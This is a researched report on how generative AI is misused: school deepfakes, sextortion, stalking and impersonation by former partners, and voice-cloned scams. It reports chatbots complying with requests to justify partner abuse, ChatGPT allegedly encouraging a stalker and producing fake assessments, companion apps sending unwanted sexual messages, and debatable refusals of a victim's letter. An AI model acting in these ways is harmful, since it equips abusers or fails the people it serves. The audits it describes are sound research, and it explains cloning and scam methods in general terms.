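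Adults can also be targets. About three years ago, eighth-graders in Indianapolis made a nude deepfake of their teacher and sent it around the school and to her sons. The teacher, who has since changed districts, says adults still mention it almost daily.

In CDT's poll, 40% of students and 29% of teachers knew of some kind of deepfake of a person connected with their school, while 15% of students knew of a sexual one. This suggests that most of the deepfakes students hear about involve mockery, impersonation or something else without nudity. Researchers have paid these much less attention, though a fake of a classmate saying something racist, for example, could do serious damage. Survey questions would also miss some uses. A 16-year-old in Canada told the Wall Street Journal that he had used a ten-second voice message to build a chatbot that talks like a girl he likes, who doesn't know it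 exists.

### Blackmail by strangers

In sextortion, someone threatens to spread sexual images of a victim unless the victim provides money, images or acts. Offenders used to need a real picture, usually one the victim had sent. They can now generate one, so a boy who has never sent anyone a nude can still be threatened.

The Wall Street Journal reports that Elijah Heacock, 16, died by suicide after a stranger threatened to spread AI-generated nude photographs of him unless he paid. The paper also reports that criminals have run the same scheme against other teenage boys, some of whom died by suicide. Knowing that the picture is fake is little comfort to a victim who expects his friends and family to believe it.

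It is unclear how often sextortion uses a generated image rather than a real one. Thorn asked about sextortion in the same survey but left those results for a separate report, so its 6% figure doesn't show how many victims faced a demand.

A frightened teenager first needs an adult who will stay calm. Thorn found that 62% of young people who had never been targeted expected they would tell a parent, but only 34% of the 82 who had been targeted had done so. For the police, the figures were 53% and 21%. Common Sense Media found that only 13% of teenagers who had seen AI sexual content would be comfortable talking to a teacher or school counsellor about it, and many feared being blamed or losing their phone.

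### Two schools

404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* reports that a first-year student at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania paid for a subscription to an app from Apple's store and allegedly used it to make sexual images of five girls in his class. In early December 2025 he told friends on Snapchat that his parents had taken his phone away. They had found out about his spending, but not what it was for. He boasted of spending $250, in messages he said he was sending from a school-issued device.

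He stayed away from school the next morning. The girls and his friends went in, and one of the girls texted her mother that the friends were now denying they had seen anything. Parents allege that the administration failed the students in the weeks that followed. A lack of rules would not explain such a failure, because Radnor already had policies on bullying, harassment and sexual violence, and Pennsylvania had made malicious deepfakes a crime in 2024. The school and the police gave conflicting accounts of events, and the dispute drew in the state's governor, Josh Shapiro.

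The Louisiana case went worse for the victim. In autumn 2025, AI-generated nude images spread through a middle school, and a girl who appeared in them started a fight with a boy she accused of making them. The school expelled her. The authorities charged two boys only afterwards, in what the state senator who wrote Louisiana's new deepfake law believes is the first prosecution under it. WIRED's list includes a victim who was temporarily expelled, presumably the same girl.

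A fight is easy to prove, whereas finding out who made a picture on a private phone takes weeks. A school that handles each offence as soon as it has proof will therefore tend to punish the angry victim first. This school had some justification for punishing violence as it would have in any other fight, but it could have delayed the expulsion until it knew more about the images.

In Hingham, the girl's mother complained under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. After nearly five months, the school district replied that there was too little evidence that the conduct had occurred in its schools. The boy, who had admitted making the image, faced no formal discipline. If a district considers only conduct on its premises, it will often be unable to act on a deepfake made at home and sent by phone, even when the victim is in class the next day with students who have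 seen it.

These cases suggest that boys usually go unpunished. But according to 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows*, 71% of teachers told CDT that students caught sharing such images had been referred to the police, expelled or suspended for more than three days. Both can be true, because teachers can describe only the cases that reached the staff, and severe punishments are the ones they hear about. In Thorn's survey, about a third of the victims under 18 had reported the person to their school.

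Schools' duties are gradually becoming more specific. Education Week (2026) reports that Illinois has told all its schools to add deepfakes to their cyberbullying policies, and that several districts elsewhere have already done so. An expert it interviewed wants these policies to name the person a student should report to, because the first reaction can affect how the student recovers. Since few victims come forward, naming that person is probably more useful than adding penalties.

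### Offenders or pupils?

American federal law makes it a crime to generate a sexual image of a minor, even when the person who makes it is also a minor. In 2023, Florida police arrested two middle-school pupils for allegedly making nude images of classmates aged 12 and 13. The arrests, the first of their kind, relied on a state law that makes it a felony to share altered sexual images of someone without their consent.

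Steel argues against relying on the criminal law. The law has no exception for teenagers who both agree to an image, so they depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. Steel would exempt consensual images between people of the same age group, and start teaching children about these tools before they turn 13. The argument depends partly on how common the behaviour is, so it is weaker if the 55.3% is far too high, although even Common Sense Media's 8% is too many teenagers to prosecute.

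Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who handles intimate-image abuse, says that such cases are under-reported, under-investigated and under-prosecuted. Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center worries that students will feel free to do as they like if they think staff are oblivious. Neither is talking about couples who agreed to make a picture, and for those couples Steel's exception is compatible with Goldberg's complaint. The disagreement is about a 13-year-old who uses AI to make a nude image of a classmate without asking.

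Annika Martin, who is suing the company behind Grok, says that a boy who makes a sexual deepfake of a girl today would once have drawn on her yearbook photograph with a marker. Now he can go to jail or spend his life on a sex-offender list. Blaming the toolmaker helps her lawsuit, but the comparison is a good one. Making a deepfake takes about as much thought as the drawing did, and the consequences for both children are far greater.

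Education would correct some misunderstandings. A fifth of the teenagers in Thorn's survey thought it was legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor, and 23% of those who had seen AI sexual content told Common Sense Media that it does less harm than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". But most teenagers don't hold these beliefs, and a lesson on the law won't stop a boy who wants revenge. Steel's proposal is based on programmes that challenge myths about rape, not on trials with young people who had made deepfakes. The case for prosecution has a similar weakness, since a penalty deters only those who expect someone to report them. For a first offence by a young teenager, education backed by a real school penalty seems better, with prosecution kept for repeated, paid or threatening conduct.

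A school can separate the two pupils without waiting for a prosecutor. In Indianapolis, the boys got a year on a programme resembling probation and were found at fault for sexual harassment after a Title IX complaint. But the school had asked the teacher to keep teaching them, and when she refused, the district moved her.

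## How do partners, former partners and stalkers use generative AI?

Court records show that former partners and stalkers have used generative AI to make sexual deepfakes of women and to impersonate them. There is much less evidence for other feared uses, such as forging evidence in custody disputes or using a chatbot to help with surveillance. A partner has years of photographs of the woman, often her passwords, and a good idea of her routine, whereas a schoolboy who targets a classmate usually starts with a picture from her Instagram page.

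### What a partner already has

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of monitoring, isolation, threats and humiliation that one partner uses to restrict the other's freedom. The sociologist Evan Stark set out the idea in a 2007 book, when research on domestic violence mostly counted violent incidents. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) summarises his argument as a shift of attention from incidents to the pattern of domination.

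On this account, a single act is hard to judge by itself. Many couples happily share their phones' locations, but sharing becomes control when one partner can't refuse without being punished. The partner who insists on it will usually call it love or worry.

Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, describes the case of Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled her abuser. He got into the cloud accounts linked to the watch and found her emergency accommodation. After she moved, a private investigator he had hired found her again. When she reported this, the police told her that no crime had occurred because she had "not come to any harm". They were looking for a harmful incident, whereas Stark argued that the pattern of behaviour is itself the harm.

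Mina's abuser needed no AI and probably little technical skill. A stranger would have had to break into those accounts, but people who live together tend to know each other's passwords or share the devices that store them. Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) note in *Traces of Abuse* that domestic abusers often have extensive access to their partners' devices, and that a partner may have agreed to an intimate recording but not to its distribution. An abuser also has the victim's voice messages, which are enough to clone her voice, and knows her routines, friends and employer. If the couple have children, she may be unable to block him because they have to stay in contact about school and handovers.

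Generative AI therefore adds less to a current partner's power than to a stranger's. It probably matters more after a separation, when the victim has changed her passwords and taken her phone with her. A former partner who never had an intimate picture of her can now make a fake one from a holiday photograph.

### Sexual deepfakes of former partners

The best-documented use is harassment with generated sexual images. According to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, a statement by federal prosecutors in Ohio, James Strahler harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent them nude images of themselves, some real and some generated. He made videos showing one woman having sex with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He also told the women's mothers to send him nude photographs of themselves or he would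 circulate the images of their daughters. He had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone.

Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, and prosecutors believe his was the first conviction under the Take It Down Act. WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in September to 15 years. The sentence doesn't show how a court would punish deepfakes of a former partner alone, because Strahler also admitted producing obscene images of child sexual abuse using the faces of boys from his community. The prosecutors call the women his exes in the headline of their statement, but they don't specify how many of the six had been in a relationship with him.

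Current and former partners commit most image-based sexual abuse, according to research that Wyss and colleagues cite. The same may not be true of deepfakes, because that research covers image-based abuse in general, including real recordings, which partners are in the best position to get. A deepfake needs only an ordinary photograph, so acquaintances and strangers may well account for a larger share.

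The same change makes offenders harder to identify. Wyss and colleagues imagine a man who secretly films himself having sex with his girlfriend and uploads the video after she leaves him. She knows at once who made it. The police can recognise his flat and tattoos, and the file may contain information about the recording. If he uploads a deepfake instead, only the timing points to him, because anyone who has seen her photographs online could have made it. His phone may still hold the app, the source pictures and a copy of the video, but the police need some other reason to suspect him before they can search it.

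This reasoning is based on invented scenarios, not a study of investigations. It also applies better to revenge than to control. A man who wants his former partner to obey him usually has to let her know who is making the threat. Strahler, for example, left voicemails. Anonymity is more useful to someone who only wants to humiliate her.

### Impersonation

The strongest case of impersonation is that of James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, who stalked more than a dozen women online between 2008 and 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025) describes the women as friends, relatives and acquaintances, and calls none of them a partner. Florence hacked into their accounts, stole photographs, altered them to make the women appear nude, and posted them with the women's names and home addresses.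 He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms.

Florence used one victim's name, picture and personal details to program at least three chatbots, which posed as her in sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her. He targeted another woman with an older method, a fake online profile that described her supposed sexual preferences, gave her address and invited men to get in touch. The two methods have the same aim, but unlike a profile, a chatbot can reply to each person at any hour and keep them interested.

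With both methods, strangers do much of the harassing. Some of the people who contacted Florence's victims demanded real sexual images and threatened to send the doctored ones to their families and employers. Many of the women were still receiving such messages when a judge sentenced Florence to nine years in prison in July 2025. He had pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse images.

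AI can account for only part of this case, because most of the 16 years came before modern image generators and chatbots. The prosecutors also describe the pictures as "AI-generated or photoshopped" without saying how many were of each kind. The case does show that a stalker has set chatbots to impersonate a woman and send strangers to her. A former partner could plausibly do the same with better material.

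### False evidence

The use of AI-fabricated evidence in custody disputes is plausible but so far not well documented. A parent seeking custody has a strong motive to forge evidence, and a family court often has to choose between two accounts of what happened in private. Generative AI can produce a threatening voice message, a set of texts or a photograph of a bruise. It also gives an abuser a new way to dismiss a genuine recording, by claiming it was faked.

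In April 2026, a San Francisco woman anonymously sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Her lawyers allege, in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), that he used the chatbot to produce dozens of documents that looked like clinical assessments of her. They say one gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her a score of 26%, and that several listed a citation style that appears to come from the American Psychological Association but doesn't exist.

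According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), the complaint alleges that he spread these reports among her friends, family, colleagues and clients. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts. The man was arrested in January 2026 on charges including communicating bomb threats, and a court found him incompetent to stand trial.

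Some of these allegations should be easier to prove than others. The woman can show what is in the reports he sent her. But she has no direct access to his conversations with ChatGPT, which are the only way to tell which accusations he supplied and which the software added. A psychologist would quickly recognize that the reports were bogus, but a client who received one might not. Even a client who did would learn that something was badly wrong in the woman's private life.

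### Advice and encouragement

Brett Dadig, a podcaster from near Pittsburgh, stalked 11 women in five states in 2025. He met most of them at gyms. He followed some from work, turned up uninvited at their homes, published their names and locations, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. He violated protection orders that two of them had obtained.

Federal prosecutors charged Dadig with 14 counts in December 2025. They alleged in *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2025) that he had relied on a chatbot's advice when he tried to meet women at gyms. Court Watch, a news site that covers court filings, reports from the indictment that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". It allegedly told him that he might meet his future wife at a gym, that he should keep messaging women, and that the "haters"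 his podcast attracted were good for business. Several of these replies are known only from Dadig's own account. The indictment, as TribLive quotes it, also alleged that he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior".

Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in October to nearly four years in prison.

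The conviction establishes the stalking and the threats but nothing about ChatGPT, because using a chatbot is not an element of any of those crimes. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) mentions the chatbot only as something the indictment had detailed. Because Dadig pleaded guilty, there was no trial to test the claim about the chatbot against the chat logs. His lawyer offered a different explanation, saying Dadig had bipolar disorder and was manic that year. Both explanations could be true, since flattering replies may affect someone in that state most, but neither the plea nor the sentence settles how much the replies mattered.

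The reported replies to Dadig contained no instructions for tracking anyone, only general encouragement that ChatGPT might have given to any lonely man who asked about his future wife. The chat logs would be needed to establish whether he had told ChatGPT what he was doing to the women. The case is therefore weak evidence that stalkers get practical advice on monitoring from chatbots, though such use remains plausible.

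### Messages that present control as care

An abuser can also ask a chatbot to write what he will say to his partner. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), University of Barcelona researchers Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch tested how six chatbots respond to such requests. They also wrote *Same violence, different answer*.

The researchers built 320 fictional scenarios by combining five kinds of relationship, from marriage to none at all, with four kinds of digital abuse (sexual images, tracking, harassment and threats), four histories of consent and four degrees of resistance by the victim. They worded each scenario in five slightly different ways, which made 1,600 requests. Each request asked for a short message in the abuser's voice that justified what he was doing. The researchers sent all 1,600 to each chatbot on a single day in December 2025.

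| Chatbot | Refused | Complied with a warning | Complied without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3 | 3 | 1,594 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 6 | 5 | 1,589 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 13 | 1,573 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 68 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 43 | 11 |

Four of the six chatbots refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT refused 91.1% and Claude 96.6%, and the requests they complied with were mostly about partners. ChatGPT complied with 19.1% of requests about a long-term partner and 3.4% of those about a stranger. Claude complied 54 times, mostly with requests that involved tracking. The couple were married or living together in 30 of these cases, and the victim was a stranger in one. In some scenarios, the woman had already blocked the man, reported him or consulted a lawyer. Claude complied with one of those requests, while ChatGPT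 complied with 9% of them, about the same as its overall rate.

To isolate the effect of the relationship, Lyu and colleagues tested each chatbot with 300 pairs of requests that differed only in the words identifying the victim. One version used a label such as "my wife" or "my partner", and the other used one such as "a stranger" or "an acquaintance from work". ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often with the intimate version, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The other four chatbots complied with nearly everything, so the comparison could not measure the effect of the relationship on them.

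These ratios don't show how often the chatbots fail. The researchers drew more of the pairs from the kinds of scenario where chatbots had already complied, because two refusals can't show whether the label made a difference. The full set of 1,600 is a better guide to the failure rate, but it doesn't measure real use, because the researchers invented the requests and spread them evenly across the scenarios. Nobody outside the companies knows how many abusers ask for such messages.

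The reason the label matters so much is uncertain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the training text mixes acceptable and abusive talk between couples, or that words like "wife" are associated with reconciliation and legitimate authority. A simpler possible explanation is that many couples agree to track each other, so a request about a wife's phone looks less suspicious than one about a stranger's. That would fit Claude's failures but wouldn't excuse them, since many of the scenarios included the woman's refusal.

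A message that defends tracking a wife doesn't tell her husband how to do it, and a chatbot that writes one might still refuse to give instructions. The audit didn't test whether chatbots would refuse. It also counted every message as a failure, although a novelist or someone who trains counsellors might have a good reason to want one.

Lyu and colleagues argue that abusers' justifications are themselves harmful. Abusers have long denied responsibility, played down the injury or blamed the victim, and these excuses can discourage a woman from seeking help. A chatbot now produces them on request. The argument is reasonable, but a chatbot is more likely to add polish and volume, like the dozens of reports in the San Francisco lawsuit, than to supply excuses abusers lacked. No experiment has yet shown that a partner finds the chatbot's excuses more convincing than the abuser's own.

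The four permissive chatbots were able to refuse. All six chatbots refused almost everything when the researchers began each request with a short preamble citing the European Union's directive on violence against women. Criticising a chatbot after it had complied worked only within that conversation. In new conversations a week later, ChatGPT and Claude complied again with 98.6% and 100%, respectively, of the requests they had complied with before. This is unsurprising, because one user's complaint doesn't change a deployed model.

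Victims ask chatbots for help too. In June 2026, Chang and colleagues gave seven widely used models a scenario in which a woman wants to write to a partner who has been pressing to see her location. She plans to apologise for objecting and to accept all the blame. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in all nine languages tested. The other five declined outright 70% of the time in English but only 20% in Chinese. Across all the languages together, the models were more likely to describe the partner's behaviour as controlling when he claimed to be looking after her, even though presenting control as protection is supposed to make it harder to recognise.

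An outright refusal may not always be the best outcome, though the researchers treat it as such. A woman who expects violence that evening may have good reason to placate her partner, and she can predict his reaction better than the chatbot can. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally consult survivors.

### Four types of chatbot abuse

McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, sort the abuse by what the chatbot contributes:

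- In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot starts it without particular prompting, for example when a companion app sends its user unwanted sexual messages.
- In chatbot-enabled abuse, it gives a user advice, tools or encouragement for abusing someone else.
- In chatbot-simulated abuse, it acts out rape, incest or child sexual abuse with the user in a role-play.
- In chatbot-normalising abuse, it agrees with misogynistic statements or makes light of violence.

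Partners and stalkers mostly appear under the second type. The Barcelona requests also belong partly to the fourth, because a message that justifies abuse both equips the abuser and tells him he is right. Florence's chatbots are harder to classify, because they dealt with strangers without him, but only because he had programmed them to. The third type may also have victims outside the chat. In *Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, an interview published by the European women's network WAVE, Kiera Brodie of Refuge says, without giving a number, that some people have practised abusive behaviour on AI companions before trying it in a real relationship.

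McGlynn and colleagues, who propose a criminal offence of dangerously deploying a chatbot, reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on this kind of abuse. The proportion means little, since it depends on how widely they searched. Six of the 12 were about one companion app, Replika, nine used data from 2023 or earlier, and only five were peer-reviewed. Just one described the harm as violence against women. Studies this old and narrow can't establish how abusers use the chatbots of 2026.

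### The commoner methods

Referrals to Refuge's specialist team for technology-related abuse rose by more than 62% in 2025 compared with 2024, and referrals of survivors under 30 rose by 24%. These figures cover all technology-related abuse, including GPS trackers, hacked accounts and harassment on social media, and Refuge doesn't publish the share that involved AI alongside them. Family Law's *Emerging domestic abuse risks linked to wearable technology and AI, Refuge reports* (2026) nevertheless introduces the same numbers as a rise in the misuse of wearable devices and AI.

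Brodie says the 62% rise compares the first nine months of 2025 with the whole of 2024, which conflicts with Refuge's own announcement. The announcement is the safer source. Refuge reports that the last quarter of 2025 was its busiest ever, so if Brodie's version were right, the full-year total would have more than doubled. Brodie also says that survivors and professionals have become better at identifying this kind of abuse, which may explain part of the rise in either case.

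Brodie also objects to the attention AI receives. She says people discussing intimate images jump to deepfakes, and those discussing stalking jump to spyware, although much stalking happens through a compromised iCloud or email account. As a result, people underestimate simpler methods, which can do just as much damage.

The court cases support her. Jason Subirana of Dover, New Hampshire, stalked three women while he was in relationships with them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Dover Man Sentenced to 41 Months in Federal Prison* (2025), he invented a stalker and kept up the pretense for five years using anonymous phone numbers and email accounts. None of this requires AI. Even Florence and Strahler, whose cases became known for their use of AI, relied heavily on hacked accounts, phone calls and text messages.

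A woman leaving an abuser, then, is likely to gain more from checking which devices and recovery addresses are linked to her accounts than from worrying about deepfakes. She may need advice on when to make changes, because Brodie warns that deleting an account or changing a number can alert the abuser and increase the danger. A woman who had never let anyone take a nude picture of her could once be fairly sure that a former partner didn't have one. Now a former partner can make a fake one with generative AI, even if her accounts are secure.

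## How do scams that copy a known voice or face work?

A scammer can use generative AI to copy the voice or face of someone the victim trusts, such as a daughter, a police officer or a television presenter. These scams also rely on panic, secrecy and payment methods that predate the technology, and the simplest defences against those still work.

### How software copies a voice

In voice cloning, an encoder typically converts a short recording of a person into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that describes how the person sounds regardless of the words spoken. A generator then uses the embedding to produce audio of that voice reading a written script.

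To train an encoder, developers often use recordings of thousands of people, labelled by speaker. They adjust it until two recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people don't. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Lists with identical proportions score 1, and lists with nothing in common score about 0. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested six such encoders, whose lists contained 192 to 512 numbers.

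Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that a voice changes with mood, health, age and microphone, so a match between two recordings is only probable. An embedding, which represents a voice as a list of numbers, therefore can't identify a speaker as reliably as a fingerprint. If a scammer clones a young woman's voice from a birthday video, the clip only captures how she sounded at the party. To make her sound terrified, the generator has to use what it learned from other voices, but few parents have heard their daughter terrified often enough to notice the mistakes.

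Some tools start from speech instead of text. *When voices can be cloned* defines voice conversion as changing the speaker's timbre while keeping the words. A scammer using it could speak normally, with their own pauses and emphasis, but sound like someone else.

A few seconds of speech are enough to make a recognisable clone of a voice. In tests of *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' ratings of the clone's resemblance to the speaker rose only from 3.87 with a two-second sample to 4.03 with eight seconds. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, accepts samples of 3 to 30 seconds and works best with 20 to 30. It begins speaking about a tenth of a second after it gets the text, which is fast enough for a live call. Moderate background noise in the recording made it skip 29% to 49% of the words. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a system that clones voices in 11 languages.

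### A family-emergency call, step by step

The caller first has to find a family to target. Some scammers search social media for details such as where relatives live, according to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), which summarizes a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission. AI could speed up the search, but anyone can do it by hand.

The scammer then needs a sample of the relative's voice, which was unnecessary before cloning. In the older version of this fraud, the caller sobs something like "Grandma, it's me" and relies on tears, a bad line and the victim's guess at a name. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that scammers can now take speech from videos that people post on Instagram or TikTok.

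In the fake kidnapping call that Arshad describes, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, in the San Francisco Bay Area, answered an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter in a panic, apologising and saying she loved her mother, then stopped the audio. If the voice was a clone, it had to last only a few seconds and did not have to answer questions.

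The man ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her, and told her to get dressed and leave at once. She followed his instructions for five hours. Such orders keep the victim from checking the story, and AI has not changed this part of the fraud.

Del Mastro wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. The man finally told her that her daughter would be at a grocery store. When her daughter wasn't there, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work the whole time. Scammers also ask for cryptocurrency, payment-app transfers or the numbers on gift cards, because these payments are hard to reverse.

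Cloning changes how the caller gets the voice and how he gets the victim to recognize it. It also lets him imitate more people. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports the bureau's observation that these "distress scams" have spread from grandparents to other relatives and to friends.

### How anyone knows it was AI

The claim that Del Mastro heard a clone rests on her belief that the voice was her daughter's, but the speaker could have been an accomplice. Martinez police are investigating.

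Other cases have similar gaps. In October 2026, the sheriff's office in Osceola County, Florida, said that scammers had cloned the voice of its officer Steve Moser and left a resident a voicemail. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports similar calls in Georgia and Pennsylvania, about warrants and missed jury duty, in which nobody explicitly mentioned AI. A voicemail is better evidence than a remembered call because an expert can examine it, but Cole mentions no such examination.

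Better proof would come from a recording that experts have analysed, a suspect's computer, or a cloning company's account records. For the fake call in President Biden's voice in January 2024, for example, the public record includes the names of the man who made the audio for $150 and the service he used.

National statistics also depend on whether victims believe AI was used. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints "referencing AI" in 2025. Distress scams accounted for just over $5 million of the losses. In a Gallup survey that Arshad cites, 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. Arshad notes that this figure may be too low, because victims don't always realise that AI was used. It could also be too high, because people who have read about voice cloning may assume that any convincing voice was cloned.

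Criminals almost certainly use cloned voices in fake emergency calls, since the tools are good enough and one of the best known costs as little as $5 a month. No one knows what share of these calls involve cloning, and in most individual cases it is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Investment adverts with a celebrity's face

Scammers who use adverts wait for victims to respond, rather than seeking them out as in an emergency call. They pick a celebrity whom people trust, ideally on financial matters, and can easily find a sample to copy because hours of interviews are online.

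AI helps a fraudster most in producing the clip. Fraudsters once had to use a photograph and an invented quotation, but they can now clone the celebrity's voice and alter the mouth in a real interview to match a new script, or generate the whole scene. They may soon need only one tool for both picture and sound. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes a small addition to a model that generates video with sound. Its voices resembled the real speakers more closely than those of six competing systems, though the speech contained more wrong words.

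The rest is conventional fraud. The scammer buys an advert on a social network or video site, and the advert links to a form that collects the victim's name and phone number. A salesperson rings and suggests a small first deposit. A fake trading account then shows a profit, which persuades the victim to pay in more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers delay or demand fees. They can use chatbots for some of the selling, which goes on for weeks in some schemes.

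Cole notes that 404 Media reported in 2024 on YouTube adverts that used cloned celebrity voices. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures for 2025 included losses from investment schemes that used deepfakes. It is easier to prove that an advert is fake than that a phone call is, because anyone can save the clip, the celebrity can deny having said the words, and investigators can often find the original interview and compare it with the advert.

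Fraudsters have also used fake faces in live video calls. In 2024, a Hong Kong finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid about $25.6 million after a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arshad reports that he had suspected a phishing attempt but dropped his doubts because the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he knew.

### Can listeners hear the difference?

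Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both were the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time, the result that Bengio and colleagues cite. Listeners rarely said yes to clips of two different people with similar voices, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

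Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They were right about 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In Tang and Groh's study, 1,290 listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker in only 59% of responses. But they accepted a second real recording of the speaker in only 69%, perhaps because the recordings came from different interviews and podcasts. The gap between clones and real speech was therefore ten percentage points. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, the median listener accepted every real pair and 83.3% of the pairs with a clone, a gap of about 17 points. The newer clones may therefore be better than the 59% figure suggests, though the two studies used different cloning systems and speakers.

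The share of correct answers depends partly on how readily a listener calls any voice human. Researchers separate this habit from real ability with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

If the task is to spot human voices, the hit rate is the share of real voices listeners call human, and the false-alarm rate is the share of AI voices they call human. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means listeners can't tell real voices from AI voices.

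In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) had 50 listeners judge real voices and clones made from about four minutes of speech. The listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. This gives a d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, of about 0.10, which is too close to zero to be evidence that they could. Another 50 listeners did much better with stock AI voices that didn't imitate a specific person, with an average d′ of 1.30.

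Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every clip, so listeners had fewer clues about which voices were real. Listeners called the real recordings human 81% of the time when the alternatives were stock voices, but only 62% when the alternatives were clones. This suggests that people who expect good fakes may start to doubt genuine calls.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested whether 22 listeners could tell AI voices from human ones in the openings of scam calls, such as a warning from a bank. A human and an AI voice each read four scripts, once calmly and once urgently, giving 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as reliably worse than guessing. They also report that d′, a measure of how well listeners told the two kinds of voice apart, was about zero.

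Those two results contradict each other if listeners had only two possible answers. With equal numbers of AI and human clips, 37.5% correct would mean that listeners labeled human clips as AI more often than they labeled AI clips as AI. In this study, a hit was an AI clip labeled as AI, so d′ would have to be negative, about −0.64 for a listener who favored neither answer.

This is probably because listeners could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers scored as wrong. If they gave that answer for a quarter of the human clips, the hit rate and false-alarm rate would be equal and d′ would be zero. The listeners probably couldn't tell the voices apart, but there is no good evidence that they did worse than chance.

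The AI clips also used two stock voices rather than cloned ones, so the experiment tests whether an automated caller can pass for a human bank employee. It doesn't test whether a clone can pass for someone the listener knows. The results may also depend heavily on the particular voices, since there were only two AI voices and two human readers. Most listeners took "um", pauses and breathing as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions of each script.

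Other results vary widely. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 listening studies, many of which reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers on deepfakes of all kinds estimated 62% accuracy for audio. Such averages combine old and new systems, and the choice of system alone can change accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

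Knowing the speaker may not help people much in spotting a cloned voice. In one study in the review, participants recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), by contrast, people who knew the cloned speaker often remarked on differences from the original. None of these experiments simulated a parent receiving a call from a child apparently in danger. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 participants a simple memory task while they listened, which didn't generally make them worse at spotting fakes, but such a task doesn't reproduce the terror a parent might feel.

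The results for video are mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people were only slightly better than chance at telling real videos of people talking from fake ones, and another in which they correctly judged at least 80% of political speeches. In the speech study, people did worse with the sound alone. A faked familiar face in an advert may therefore be easier to detect than a faked familiar voice on the phone. But an advert reaches so many people that it can make money even if nearly all of them recognise it as fake.

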